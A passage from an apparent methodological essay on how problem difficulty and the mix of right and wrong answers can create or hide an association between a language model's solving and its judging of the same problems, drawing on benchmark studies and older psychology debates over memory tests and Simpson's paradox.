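The gap grows with the square of the spread, so doubling the spread quadruples the gap. With the widest spread in the table, difficulty alone produces a gap about as large as GPT-5's on MATH. We therefore can't use the size of GPT-5's gap to rule out difficulty as the cause, though we don't know from this what the cause was.

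How a model generates its attempts can also change the spread. Many researchers set the *temperature*, which controls how random the output is, to zero so that the model always gives its most likely answer. Miller advises against doing this merely to reduce noise, and gives the example of true-or-false questions whose solving probabilities p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always solves the questions with p above one half and always fails the rest, so the variance of p triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

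The solved–unsolved gap changes too. Suppose the probability of a correct verdict rises steadily from 50 percent on the hardest of these questions to 90 percent on the easiest. With ordinary random solving attempts, the gap is 13.3 points. With solving attempts at temperature zero and the same judging, it is 20 points, because those attempts sort the questions more cleanly by difficulty.

Psychologists have found the same inflation in studies of how well people can tell whether their own answers are right. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, begin with an extreme case. Half the trials contain nothing to detect, so people guess and get 50 percent right. The other half are so clear that people get 100 percent right. Overall accuracy is 75 percent, the same as on a test of only moderately difficult trials. People will be confident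 on the clear trials and unsure on the empty ones. Confidence and accuracy would then correlate at 0.58 across the whole test, although confidence does not predict accuracy within either half.

To see whether milder variation has the same effect, Rahnev and Fleming reanalysed an experiment with 31 people. In each trial, participants decided which of two displays contained a patch with higher contrast than its neighbours, then rated their confidence on a six-point scale. The experimenters kept adjusting the contrast to hold accuracy near 71 percent, so the 500 trials analysed for each person covered a range of contrasts.

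Rahnev and Fleming calculated five standard measures of insight from three sets of trials: those at the contrast each person had seen most often, those at that contrast and the two closest to it, and all trials. All five were higher when calculated from all trials than from a single contrast, although people were no better at the task itself. The correlation between confidence and accuracy, for example, was 0.047 higher. The increase remained when each analysis used the same number of trials. It was larger for people who had seen more varied contrasts (correlations of 0.42 to 0.50, depending on the measure).

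Rahnev and Fleming also considered another cause, noise that affects people's confidence but not their perception. In a correction to their paper, they say this noise probably contributed to the two measures that adjust for task performance but not to the other three. Mixing difficulties therefore remains the better explanation for the general pattern.

The increases were modest, but the experimenters' adjustments kept most trials near a middle level of difficulty. Inflation can be much larger in a benchmark that includes both problems that nearly every model solves and problems that almost none can. Rahnev and Fleming recommend using a single level of difficulty or, failing that, analysing each level separately and averaging the results. They doubt that anyone can remove the problem entirely, since learning and lapses of attention make even identical trials vary in difficulty. Giving an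 unchanged model identical prompts avoids those two sources of variation, but the problems in a benchmark are never equally hard.

Language models show a similar pattern when researchers measure confidence instead of judging. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), models' accuracy and confidence scores for each reading-comprehension question correlated at 0.59. The correlation fell to 0.23 on questions where between 10 and 90 percent of models were correct and between 10 and 90 percent were confident. Most of the original correlation came from questions that nearly every model got right or nearly every model got wrong. Some of the drop is expected, because removing extreme cases usually weakens even a genuine correlation.

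### The same numbers with transfer

The 25-point example assumed that solving doesn't help judging, but the same numbers could arise if it did, so none of this shows that solving doesn't help.

Suppose the model's chance of solving a problem causally determines its chance of a correct verdict, which is always 30 percent plus two thirds of the chance of solving. Judging accuracy is then 30 + 60 = 90 percent on easy problems, where the model solves 90 percent, and 30 + 20 = 50 percent on hard problems, where it solves 30 percent. Every entry in the table stays the same, including the 25-point gap and the lack of a gap within each half. But if the developer trains the model to solve 90 percent of the hard problems, its judging accuracy on them rises from 50 to 90 percent.

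The two versions differ only in what happens after the training, so no analysis of the original results can tell them apart. Separating easy from hard problems doesn't help in this example. Within each half, the model is equally likely to solve every problem, so we can't check whether it judges better on problems it is more likely to solve. To learn anything from problems of equal difficulty, researchers need some that this model is more likely to solve than others. More generally, VanderWeele and Shpitser point out that testing for confounding mostly requires further experimental data or strong assumptions.

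Difficulty could also hide transfer. If harder problems led to more blatant errors in the answers shown to the judge, those answers would be easier to judge. The solved–unsolved gap could then be close to zero even if learning to solve a problem improved the model's verdict on it.

A link doesn't always disappear when researchers adjust for difficulty. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found that a model's confidence was still associated with whether its answer was correct after adjusting for case difficulty. The study measured confidence in the model's own answers rather than judgments of someone else's, and an imperfect measure of difficulty can leave some confounding. Even so, the result makes it unsafe to assume that difficulty explains all of a link just because it could.

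## Harder problems come with more wrong answers to judge

Difficulty can also lower a judging score without making any single answer harder to judge. Models get hard problems wrong more often, so a larger share of the answers to be judged are wrong. Many judges are lenient, meaning they accept correct answers much more reliably than they reject incorrect ones. A lenient judge therefore loses accuracy as problems get harder, even if its true positive and true negative rates stay the same.

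In *ProcessBench*, harder problems come with more flawed solutions. Zheng and colleagues' experts found mistakes in 52 percent of the solutions to GSM8K problems, 59 percent for MATH, and 66 and 76 percent for two Olympiad-level collections. GPT-5's accuracy on GSM8K was 97.1 percent for flawless solutions and 4.8 percent for flawed ones. If those rates stayed the same on the hardest collection, its overall accuracy would still fall from 49 to 27 percent because more of the solutions are flawed.

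The share of flawed solutions rises with difficulty, even though Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of right and wrong final answers in each collection, because more of the right answers to harder problems come from faulty reasoning. The reasoning was faulty in 3.5 percent of the right-answer solutions on GSM8K, 18.8 percent on MATH and 51.8 percent on the hardest collection. Balancing final answers is therefore not enough when the judge has to find the first wrong step.

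### Judging one's own answers

The effect is most extreme when a model judges its own answers. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 problems and accepts all 100 of its answers. Its judging accuracy is 100 percent on the problems it solved and 0 percent on the problems it failed, a gap of 100 points that it could produce without reading what it judges. Its overall judging accuracy is 70 percent, the same as its solving accuracy. The two accuracies also match for a judge that always picks its own answer from a pair.

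If the answer being judged is the same attempt that decides whether the problem counts as solved, then "solved" just means that the answer is correct. Judging accuracy on solved problems is the true positive rate, and on unsolved problems it is the true negative rate, so

gap = true positive rate − true negative rate

In this design, the gap measures how lenient the judge is, not whether solving helps with judging. It is zero both for a perfect judge and for one that tosses a coin.

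Many models judge their own answers leniently. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers in a fresh context. On average, they accepted 71 percent of their wrong answers. The odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times as high when the answer was wrong as when it was right. Sorting these verdicts by whether the model had solved the problem would therefore show a very strong association between solving and judging correctly, much of it due to leniency.

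Leniency doesn't explain all of the findings. Each model also judged wrong answers from all six models without knowing which model wrote them. Its odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how easily each model's errors passed. A model's own wrong answers are all to questions it failed, while some of the others' wrong answers are to questions it got right. The difference may therefore be partly due to the model having failed the question, although the analysis allowed for some questions being harder for a particular judge.

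Jin and colleagues checked whether the models simply favour their own answers, using a smaller set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The models did favour their own answers, but on average by 7.1 points more when those answers were wrong (95 percent interval 2.2 to 12.0). When the models answered a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible answer 79 percent of the time. A model that misreads an image the same way twice could both give a wrong answer and approve it, but Jin and colleagues say their results don't identify the mechanism.

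The same baseline matters when researchers ask whether judging is easier than solving. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent competition problems and had experts mark every step. Each model judged more of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that verifying tends to be easier. But a model that accepted every step would get the same score on both, so the higher judging scores show only that each model rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones.

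### How much of the ProcessBench gap the mix could explain

Zhang and colleagues avoided the extreme case by having GPT-4 and GPT-5 judge solutions written by other models. But those other models may have failed many of the same problems as GPT-4 and GPT-5, so those problems may have come with more flawed solutions. That would lower the two judges' accuracy on those problems, because they were right on 73 to 97 percent of error-free solutions but only 5 to 10 percent of flawed ones.

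Suppose solving has no effect, and each judge has the same two accuracy rates on solved and unsolved problems. The whole gap must then come from a difference in the share of flawed solutions. For either group of problems,

share flawed = (accuracy on error-free solutions − accuracy in the group) / (accuracy on error-free solutions − accuracy on flawed solutions)

On GSM8K, GPT-4 correctly judged 91.2 percent of error-free solutions, 4.7 percent of flawed ones and 48.6 percent of solutions to problems it had solved. If the first two rates also held on the problems it had solved, the share of flawed solutions needed to produce the third would be (91.2 − 48.6) / (91.2 − 4.7) = 42.6 / 86.5, or 49 percent. The same calculation gives the other values.

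| Model | Problems | Flawed share needed, solved problems | Flawed share needed, unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 49% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | GSM8K | 51% | 88% |
| GPT-4 | MATH | 18% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | MATH | 21% | 78.5% |

These shares would produce the entire reported gap even if solving a problem didn't help the model judge answers to it. Zhang and colleagues don't report the actual shares, and their published tables are consistent with these values.

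The way Zheng and colleagues selected solutions could produce a share near 98 percent. A hypothetical pool might contain 900 solutions to easy problems, 5 percent of them wrong, and 100 solutions to hard problems, 70 percent of them wrong. That makes 885 right solutions and 115 wrong ones. A random draw of 100 right and 100 wrong solutions would include about 61 wrong solutions to hard problems and only about 3 right ones. Balancing the whole set would therefore raise the share of wrong solutions among those to hard problems from 70 percent to about 95 percent.

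The published figures for GPT-5 on MATH show that flawed solutions were more common for problems it failed to solve than for problems it solved. Its accuracy rates imply that 61 percent of the solutions it judged were flawed, so about 732 of its 1,200 verdicts were on flawed solutions and 468 on flawless ones. It misjudged only about 59 of the flawless ones, so at least 570 of its 629 wrong verdicts on unsolved problems must have been on flawed solutions. At least 68 percent of the solutions to unsolved problems were therefore flawed, compared with at most 44 percent for solved problems.

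The scoring of the MATH attempts is in doubt, and GPT-5 probably solved far more than the reported 30.5 percent. Random scoring errors would have mixed the two groups and shrunk the gap between them, yet this gap is the largest in the study.

If the scoring mistakenly compared each attempt with the final answer in the written solution instead of the true answer, that would explain both the low solving score and the large gap. A correct attempt would count as a failure whenever the written solution ended in a wrong answer. Nearly all the "solved" problems would then have written solutions with the right final answer, and 18.8 percent of such solutions on MATH contain a flaw, compared with the 21 percent needed to match the table.

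The solving score would fall to 30.5 percent only if the scoring also missed about two in five genuine matches, perhaps because the same answer can be written in different ways. About 77 percent of the solutions to "unsolved" problems would then be flawed, compared with the 78.5 percent the table requires.

This explanation is a conjecture, and a close numerical fit doesn't prove it. If it's right, the MATH gap is almost no evidence about solving ability. Zhang and colleagues released their data, so anyone can settle the question by counting flawed solutions among the solved and unsolved problems and checking a sample of the scored attempts.

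### Whether easier tasks are easier to judge

The mix of right and wrong answers also complicates comparisons between whole tasks. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 21 models judge answers on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku to graduate-level science. Each judge assessed answers from the same set of models, including itself. Judging accuracy on a benchmark closely tracked solving accuracy, and they conclude that tasks that are easy to solve tend to be easy to verify. But a lenient judge whose error rates on right and wrong answers stayed fixed would also score higher on easy tasks, because more of the answers there are right.

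They also calculated *verifier gain*, which measures how much a judge would help if a model kept trying until the judge accepted an answer. With unlimited attempts, the share of final answers that are correct equals the judge's *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct. If a is solving accuracy, T the true positive rate and F the share of incorrect answers that the judge accepts, then

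precision = aT / (aT + (1 − a)F)

gain = precision − a

A judge that accepts every answer has a gain of zero, even if its accuracy is high. Lu and colleagues found that models judged their own answers more accurately on easier tasks, but their verdicts were no more useful there, as gain had essentially no correlation with solving accuracy across tasks.

Accuracy and gain can diverge, as shown by the lenient judge from earlier, which accepts 90 percent of correct answers and rejects 50 percent of incorrect ones.

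| Solving accuracy | Judging accuracy | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 31% | 11 points |
| 50% | 70% | 64% | 14 points |
| 80% | 82% | 88% | 8 points |

Gain also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, because there is little left to improve when most answers are already right. So the flat result for self-judging doesn't establish that models judge equally well on easy and hard tasks.

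When models judged answers from other models, gain did rise with solving accuracy. Judges may have been more skilful on the easier tasks, or those tasks may have been types that are easier to check. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Nine benchmarks are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

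The mix of right and wrong answers can also distort comparisons between models. A stronger solver that judges its own answers has more correct ones to judge, which raises its judging accuracy if it is lenient. Lu and colleagues found that stronger solvers judged their own answers more accurately but also accepted a larger share of their mistakes.

This effect doesn't fully explain the correlation across models. When models judged answers from other model families, so that every judge saw a similar mix of answers, better solvers were still more accurate judges and accepted slightly fewer wrong answers.

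In *Hard2Verify*, all the judges assessed the same 1,860 steps, so differences in the mix of correct and incorrect steps can't explain why some did better. The weakest accepted almost every step. Llama-3.3-70B's published scores imply that it accepted about 98 percent of correct steps but rejected only about 10 percent of incorrect ones. Pandit and colleagues note that the better judges also tended to be better at solving math problems. They suggest that judging may require some minimum solving ability, but differences in general ability could produce the same ordering.

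### Removing the effect of the mix

The simplest remedy is to calculate the true positive and true negative rates separately for solved and unsolved problems. If the mix of right and wrong answers causes the whole gap, neither rate will differ between the two groups. Zhang and colleagues split their verdicts by whether the model solved the problem and by whether the solution was flawed, but they don't publish results for the two splits combined.

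Calculating balanced accuracy over a whole test doesn't correct for difficulty. Suppose 80 of 100 answers to easy problems are correct, but only 20 of 100 answers to hard problems are. A judge that accepts every answer to an easy problem and rejects every answer to a hard one has true positive and true negative rates of 80 percent. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 80 percent, even though it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on any problem.

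Averaging each problem's balanced accuracy gives this judge 50 percent, the same as guessing. *VerifierBench* (2026) uses this approach to test programs that models write to check the work of AI agents. It averages the two rates over tasks and reports their sum minus 100, so a program that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100.

Researchers can also show the judge equal numbers of right and wrong answers to each problem. Zhou and colleagues picked four correct and four incorrect answers, where possible, from the 64 each model gave to a problem. If a model had given fewer than four correct answers, they kept them all and filled the remaining places with incorrect ones. The mix still varied with difficulty on the hardest and easiest problems, so they needed to report the two rates separately as well.

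Wrong answers to hard problems can be more convincing than wrong answers to easy ones, even when there are equal numbers of each. When judging math answers, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models mostly fail on hard problems, while weak models also get many easy ones wrong. In a pool of answers from many models, strong models will therefore produce a larger share of the wrong answers on hard problems than on easy ones, and judges will miss more of the wrong answers to hard problems.

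To prevent this, researchers can take all the answers from one model or compare only answers written by the same model. The model that wrote the answers should not be one of the judges being compared, because it may be at a disadvantage when judging its own answers, as with the pairs Tan and colleagues built.

### What balancing leaves out

A model can supply both a right and a wrong answer only to problems that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k attempts include both is

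1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

With eight attempts, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is 99 percent for a problem the model solves half the time, 57 percent for one it solves 90 percent of the time and 8 percent for one it solves 99 percent of the time. The chances are the same for problems it fails at those rates. Keeping only problems with both right and wrong answers therefore removes most of the easiest and hardest ones.

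More attempts recover some of these problems. With 64 attempts, the chance of keeping a problem the model solves 99 percent of the time rises to 47 percent. But more attempts won't produce a correct answer to a problem the model can't solve at all, such as many of the research problems Son and colleagues collected. An expert or a stronger model could supply the correct answers, but then the right and wrong answers would have different writers, and the judge might learn to recognise the writer instead of the mistake.

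Filtering also affects some models more than others. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) examines multiple-choice questions filtered using five models' answers. Between the full set and the questions that remained, those five models' scores fell 1.68 points more than the scores of other systems with similar overall accuracy. The remaining questions were also much harder. Models that had scored below 40 percent on the full set scored 24 to 27 percent on them, where guessing would give 25 percent. For a model that is close to guessing, whether it "solved" a question is mostly luck, so its solved–unsolved gap will be small whether or not solving helps.

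The gap may also shrink because the remaining problems cover a narrower range of difficulty, so a smaller gap on a balanced set doesn't prove that the answer mix was responsible. Researchers can check by calculating the gap twice on the remaining problems, once with the original proportions of right and wrong answers and once with equal numbers. Since the problems are the same both times, any change in the gap comes from the mix.

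## The earlier dispute over two memory tests on the same words

Psychologists argued over this kind of evidence decades before language models existed. They had people study a list of words and take two memory tests on them, then counted how many words people got right on both tests, on only one, or on neither. Many took an association between the tests as a sign that both draw on the same memory, and the lack of one as a sign that they draw on different memories. Critics answered that differences in difficulty between words can by themselves create, hide or reverse an association.

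### Recognising a word and completing it

The best-known result of this kind comes from Tulving, Schacter and Stark's *Priming Effects in Word-Fragment Completion Are Independent of Recognition Memory* (1982). They showed 24 people a list of 96 words, one every five seconds. An hour later, people took two tests on half of the words, mixed with an equal number of new ones. In the recognition test, they said whether each word had been on the list. In the fragment-completion test, they filled in missing letters, turning A--A--IN into ASSASSIN, for example. A week later, they took both tests on the other half of the list and more new words.

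Studying a word made its fragment easier to complete, an effect called *priming*. When no recognition test came first, people completed about 46 percent of the studied words and 31 percent of the new ones. The benefit was as large after a week as after an hour, although recognition had become much worse.

Tulving and colleagues then compared the two tests word by word. These are the results when the recognition test came first:

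| Words | Delay | Called "old" | Completed | Both | Both, if the tests were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied | 1 hour | 78.3% | 64.8% | 51.2% | 50.7% |
| Studied | 7 days | 57.6% | 65.1% | 38.5% | 37.5% |
| New | 1 hour | 22.6% | 54.4% | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| New | 7 days | 33.4% | 53.7% | 18.2% | 17.9% |

The last two columns almost match in every row. After an hour, people completed 65 percent of the studied words they had recognised and 63 percent of those they had not. Tulving and colleagues concluded that priming depends on something other than *episodic memory*, the memory of particular past experiences. If both tests used episodic memory, priming should have faded over the week, and people should have completed more of the words they recognised than of those they did not.

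The match is uncertain because each row is based on about 570 answers. Even if we treat those answers as independent, the two-to-three-point difference after an hour has a 95 percent interval of roughly −7 to 12 points, so the data are also consistent with a modest association.

The evidence for priming is also stronger than the evidence from the word-by-word comparison. Every word served equally often as a studied word and as a new one, so differences between words can't explain why studying helped. Those differences could still affect the comparison of recognised with unrecognised words, because people's answers determined which words went into which group.

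### Hintzman's objection

Douglas Hintzman had raised the problem before this experiment, in *On testing the independence of associations* (1972), and *Simpson's paradox and the analysis of memory retrieval* (1980). *Simpson's paradox* is the reversal of an association when groups are combined: two things go together within every group, but in the combined data more of one goes with less of the other. Schreiner (2023), in *Binding Processes in Episodic Memory*, reproduces an example from Hintzman's 1980 paper. Suppose its two groups are two kinds of word, with 100 results for each:

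| Words | Passed both tests | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Passed the second, after passing the first | Passed the second, after failing the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 20 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 100% | 75% |
| Kind B | 20 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 25% | 0% |
| All | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40% | 60% |

Within each kind, people do 25 points better on the second test with words they passed on the first than with words they failed, but in the combined row they do 20 points worse. The difference reverses because A words are hard on the first test and easy on the second, while B words are the opposite. Of the 100 words passed on the first test, 80 are B words, which people usually fail on the second.

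Complete reversals are uncommon. Kievit and colleagues cite a simulation in which they occurred in 1.67 percent of randomly generated tables. But pooling groups can mislead even without a reversal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* gives the example of a medical treatment with a 50 percent success rate overall, the same as no treatment. Yet the treatment is associated with more success among both men (about 61 percent versus 57) and women (44 percent versus 40). The overall rates are equal because men do better than women with or without treatment, and they make up a smaller share of the treated group than of the untreated group.

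Tulving and colleagues reported an apparent lack of association between the two tests. Each row of their results pools 24 people and all 192 words in the experiment. The pooled association rises if some people are better at both tests, and falls if some words are easy to recognise but hard to complete. A result near zero could mean that the tests are unrelated for any given person and word, or that opposing influences cancelled out.

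Making a separate table for each person removes the differences between people but not those between words. Schreiner and Meiser (2022), in *Measuring binding effects in event-based episodic representations*, point out that it also leaves differences specific to one person and one word, such as a word that is unusually easy for that person. For example, a nurse may find SYRINGE easy both to recognise and to complete, even if other people don't.

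Hintzman concluded that if researchers use such tables at all, they should interpret them "with extreme caution". Martin (1981) replied in *Simpson's paradox resolved* that this was a message of "hopelessness".

Pooling words does not always distort the result. Differences between words can create or hide an association only if the words differ in difficulty on both tests and those differences are related. If the A and B words had been equally easy on the second test, combining them would not have reversed the result. Researchers can check for such differences if they know or can estimate how easy each word is.

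### Correcting the table

In *Homogenizing the 2 × 2 contingency table* (1981), Arthur Flexser proposed a correction that adjusts the pooled counts to remove the part of the association that comes from differences between people and between words.

In Hintzman's example, people pass each test half the time and both tests 20 percent of the time across all 200 results, so the covariance is 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05. The averages for the two kinds of word are 20 and 80 percent on the first test and 80 and 20 percent on the second, which gives a covariance between kinds of −0.09. Subtracting this from the total leaves +0.04, the association within each kind. Dividing the covariance in the same way separates the effect of shared difficulty from the rest in a language model's results.

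Researchers have to estimate how easy each real word is from people's answers. The 1982 experiment rotated its 192 words through eight conditions, so each word contributed only about three answers to a row of the table. Three answers can only give a success rate of 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. If the same three people supply the rates for both tests, a real association within those people can also look like a difference between words, and simply subtracting the differences between words would remove that association. Estimating how easy the words are from other people's answers avoids this problem.

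Adjusting for people and words separately also leaves the nurse's advantage with SYRINGE in the table. A researcher asking whether her memory of studying the word helped with both tests should remove that advantage, because she would have found the word easy even without studying it. The advantage should stay if the question is only whether one result predicts the other.

Lars Nyberg suggested another method in 1993, which compares only words of the same kind. It builds on *Yule's Q*, a common measure of association in memory research. If a words pass both tests, b only the first, c only the second and d neither, then

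Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

Q compares the numbers of two kinds of word pairs. The a × d agreeing pairs each contain one word that passed both tests and one that failed both. The b × c disagreeing pairs each contain one word that passed only the first test and one that passed only the second. Q is 1 if all these pairs agree, −1 if all disagree and 0 if there are equally many of each.

In Hintzman's example, the combined row has 40 × 40 = 1,600 agreeing pairs and 60 × 60 = 3,600 disagreeing ones, so Q is −0.38. *Partial gamma*, the measure Nyberg recommended, adds up the pairs within each group before dividing:

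partial gamma = sum of (ad − bc) / sum of (ad + bc)

Each kind of word has 20 × 20 = 400 agreeing pairs and no disagreeing ones, so partial gamma is 1. All 3,600 disagreeing pairs in the combined row consist of an A word and a B word, and partial gamma excludes such pairs.

The method works only if researchers know which groups matter and the words within each group are alike. If a group still mixes hard and easy words, part of the original problem remains. Partial gamma is a weighted average of the groups' Q values, so positive and negative associations in different groups can cancel out. Larger groups get disproportionate weight because doubling the number of words in a group quadruples the number of pairs. Reporting each group's Q alongside the average would show whether this matters.

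Newer methods work with individual answers instead of a table. Schreiner and Meiser study how well people remember events with several parts, such as buying bread from a particular vendor at a particular bakery. They first predict each answer from the person's general memory performance and the difficulty of the question. Then they test whether the prediction errors correlate more strongly between two questions about the same event than between questions about different events.

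The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Schreiner reanalysed an experiment in which 45 people learned events made up of an animal, an object and a location, either all at once or two parts at a time. For the events learned two parts at a time, the new method showed a positive association between remembering one part and remembering another. For the same answers, Yule's Q showed a significant negative association, and the original study's measure showed no significant association.

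Q does badly in such data partly because each person's table has small counts. A single empty cell forces Q to 1 or −1. In Schreiner and Meiser's simulations, the common remedy of adding half a count to every cell produced far too many false positives.

### Changing only the second test

In *Contingent Dissociation Between Recognition and Fragment Completion*, Hayman and Tulving (1989) defended the word-by-word comparisons with new experiments. They complained that Hintzman had shown only that the paradox could occur, not that it did occur in experiments like theirs. They wrote that in their own laboratory, analysing subsets of the data had never led to a different conclusion from analysing the whole.

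Their design compares two associations instead of interpreting one. In each of two experiments, 32 students studied a list of words and took the same recognition test. They then all saw the same kind of word fragments, but half had to recall words from the list, while the other half could give any word that fitted. Only the first task requires deliberately remembering the list.

| Experiment | Fragments | Q, recalling a listed word | Q, giving any word |
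|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few solutions | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 1 | Many solutions | 0.38 | −0.17 |
| 2 | One solution | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 2 | Two solutions | 0.39 | 0.00 |

The association with recognition was stronger in every row when students tried to recall a listed word. In the first experiment, when fragments had few solutions, students who tried to recall the list produced 69 percent of the words they had recognised and 40 percent of those they had not. Students given the freer instructions produced 58 and 49 percent.

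All four differences were statistically significant, but three only just. The test statistics were 3.92, 7.17, 4.64 and 4.68, against a threshold of 3.84. Each Q comes from 16 students who each answered for 16 words, and the test treated these 256 answers as independent. If that understated the variance by 22 percent, three of the four would not be significant.

When a reviewer raised this point, Hayman and Tulving replied that a lack of independence affects the source of an association but not its reliability. That is wrong, for the same reason that three runs of one problem provide less evidence than one run each of three problems. The consistent direction of the four results is better evidence than any one of the tests, and another of their experiments gave similar results.

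Both groups had the same words and the same recognition test, so a difference in the association must come from the second test, not from easier words or an easier first test.

The weaker association with recognition under the freer instructions could still come from differences between words, because the instructions can change which words are easy. A striking word may be easy both to recognise and to recall from the list. When the instructions allow any word, the easiest answers may instead be common words, whether or not they are striking. That would weaken the association even if, among equally striking words, recognising a word did not predict whether the same person would recall it.

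Hayman and Tulving anticipated this reply. They argued that anyone who attributes the result to different hidden factors in the two tasks has given a psychological explanation, and so has accepted that the comparison is informative. They are right that it is informative, since the experiments are good evidence that the two tasks rely on different information or processes. But the experiments don't show how much of either association would remain among equally easy words.

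### Choosing the words to change the result

The evidence that Hayman and Tulving had asked for came a year later. In *Item effects in recognition and fragment completion* (1990), Hintzman and Hartry predicted and found that different subsets of words gave different associations between the two tests.

The prediction follows from Hintzman's argument. If a researcher knows how easy each word is on each test and picks a set in which some words are easy on both and the rest are hard on both, the pooled association will tend to be positive. A set in which the words that are easy on either test are hard on the other will push the association down. A person's memory systems don't change when an experimenter picks different words, so the association in a pooled table can't be a measure of those systems alone.

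This is stronger evidence than showing after the fact that some subsets differ. Anyone who divides results in enough ways will find a few odd subsets by chance, but chance doesn't explain why the differences follow a prediction.

Recognition and priming may still rely on separate memory systems. Priming lasted a week while recognition faded, and that finding doesn't depend on the pooled table. In *Information and Processes Underlying Semantic and Episodic Memory Across Tasks*, Cox and colleagues (2018) analysed differences between people and differences between words separately. They also found that the processes for identifying words are largely separate from those for remembering episodes. Tulving and colleagues may therefore have been right about priming, even though a near-zero association was weak evidence for their view.

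### What carries over to language models

Hintzman's objection about two memory tests on the same words applies unchanged to a model's solving and judging of the same problems. Choosing different problems could even make the model's solved–unsolved gap negative without any change to the model.

The objection applies equally to studies that find little or no association. Finding the two factors of 8,051 takes some work, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is easy. Other problems have simple answers but come with long written solutions in which a mistake is hard to spot. A test that mixes the two kinds could hide a real benefit of solving. So the mostly weak links that Lin and colleagues found within models don't show that solving fails to help.

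Hayman and Tulving's design would also work with models. Researchers could use a single record of which problems a model solved and have the model judge the same solutions twice, once for whether the final answer is right and once for where the first error is. If solving predicted one kind of verdict better than the other, the two kinds of judging would have to differ in what they have in common with solving, but as with the students, that difference could still come from shared difficulty.

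In the memory experiments, unlike with separate model calls, the first test can change the result of the second because people see the words again. In the 1982 experiment, people completed 31 percent of new words when they took the completion test first, but 54 percent when those words had already appeared in the recognition test.

Arthur Shimamura argued in 1985 that giving the recognition test first could hide a real association between recognising a word and completing it. Suppose that, without a recognition test, people would complete 60 percent of the words they can recognise and 30 percent of the others. If seeing the words again in the recognition test lets people complete two thirds of the words they would have missed, these figures rise to 87 and 77 percent, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 10.

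In the 1982 experiment, performance on the two tests was associated only when people took the completion test first. They later recognised 88 percent of the studied words they had completed and 71 percent of those they had not. They also wrongly called 52 percent of the new words they had completed "old", compared with 21 percent of the other new words. Tulving and colleagues attributed the association to the extra chance to study a word after completing it. Both orders used the same words, so fixed differences between words can't by themselves explain why the results differed between orders.

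Separate model calls avoid both effects, as long as no one trains the model between calls and the second prompt doesn't include the model's earlier work. If both tasks take place in one conversation, the memory researchers' problem applies again, because the model can read its own solution before it judges.

Psychologists also had to pool words or people to estimate a success rate, because a person can meet a word for the first time only once. Researchers can call a model repeatedly on the same problem, so they don't need to pool models, but when they compare problems, they are still comparing easy ones with hard ones.

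## How to measure a problem's difficulty

To find out how much of a solved–unsolved gap comes from difficulty, researchers need to compare equally hard problems, which requires a difficulty score for each problem. The score can come from the model's own pass rate, other models' results, human labels or the model's own rating. Item response theory, a statistical method, can also combine many models' results into one score. These measures often disagree, and some would remove the effect researchers are looking for.

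### The model's own pass rate

A model's pass rate over repeated attempts measures how hard a problem is for that model. With enough attempts, it does so precisely.

Researchers want to know whether a model judges better on problems it is better able to solve. The model's pass rate measures that ability, so they shouldn't hold it constant. As in the earlier example with transfer, a comparison among problems the model is equally likely to solve shows no gap in judging, even if solving ability fully determines how well the model judges.

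A single attempt has a different weakness, which is noise. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a competition problem that states √(x + 2) = 2 and asks for (x + 2)². The model chose a wrong option, but then chose the right one for all seven reworded versions. A study with one attempt per problem would have counted this one as unsolved.

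Repeating the same prompt doesn't necessarily help, because a model may fail one wording every time. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) tested 15 small models on 2,365 school science questions under 32 prompt set-ups, which varied the instructions, the order of the options and whether the prompt included solved examples. They calculated how reliably each model's results show which questions are hard for it. This *reliability* is the share of the differences between questions that would reappear in a repeat measurement. It was at most 0.65 for a single set-up, but at least 0.85 for the average of all 32, excluding two models that were close to guessing.

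The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of K measurements when each has reliability r:

reliability of the average = Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r)

At a reliability of r = 0.65, five set-ups are enough to reach 0.90. Llama-3.2-3B had a reliability of 0.34 and would need 18.

### Human labels and self-ratings

Human labels don't depend on any model's results, but they measure what people find hard. In mathematics, they usually come from the level of the competition that set the problem. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) compared such labels with results on 360 problems from the Putnam, a competition for university students. The labels had a correlation of 0.80 with contestants' scores, but the accuracy of six language models was about the same at all three difficulty levels. The narrow range of difficulty can't fully explain this, since contestants' scores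 varied strongly over the same range.

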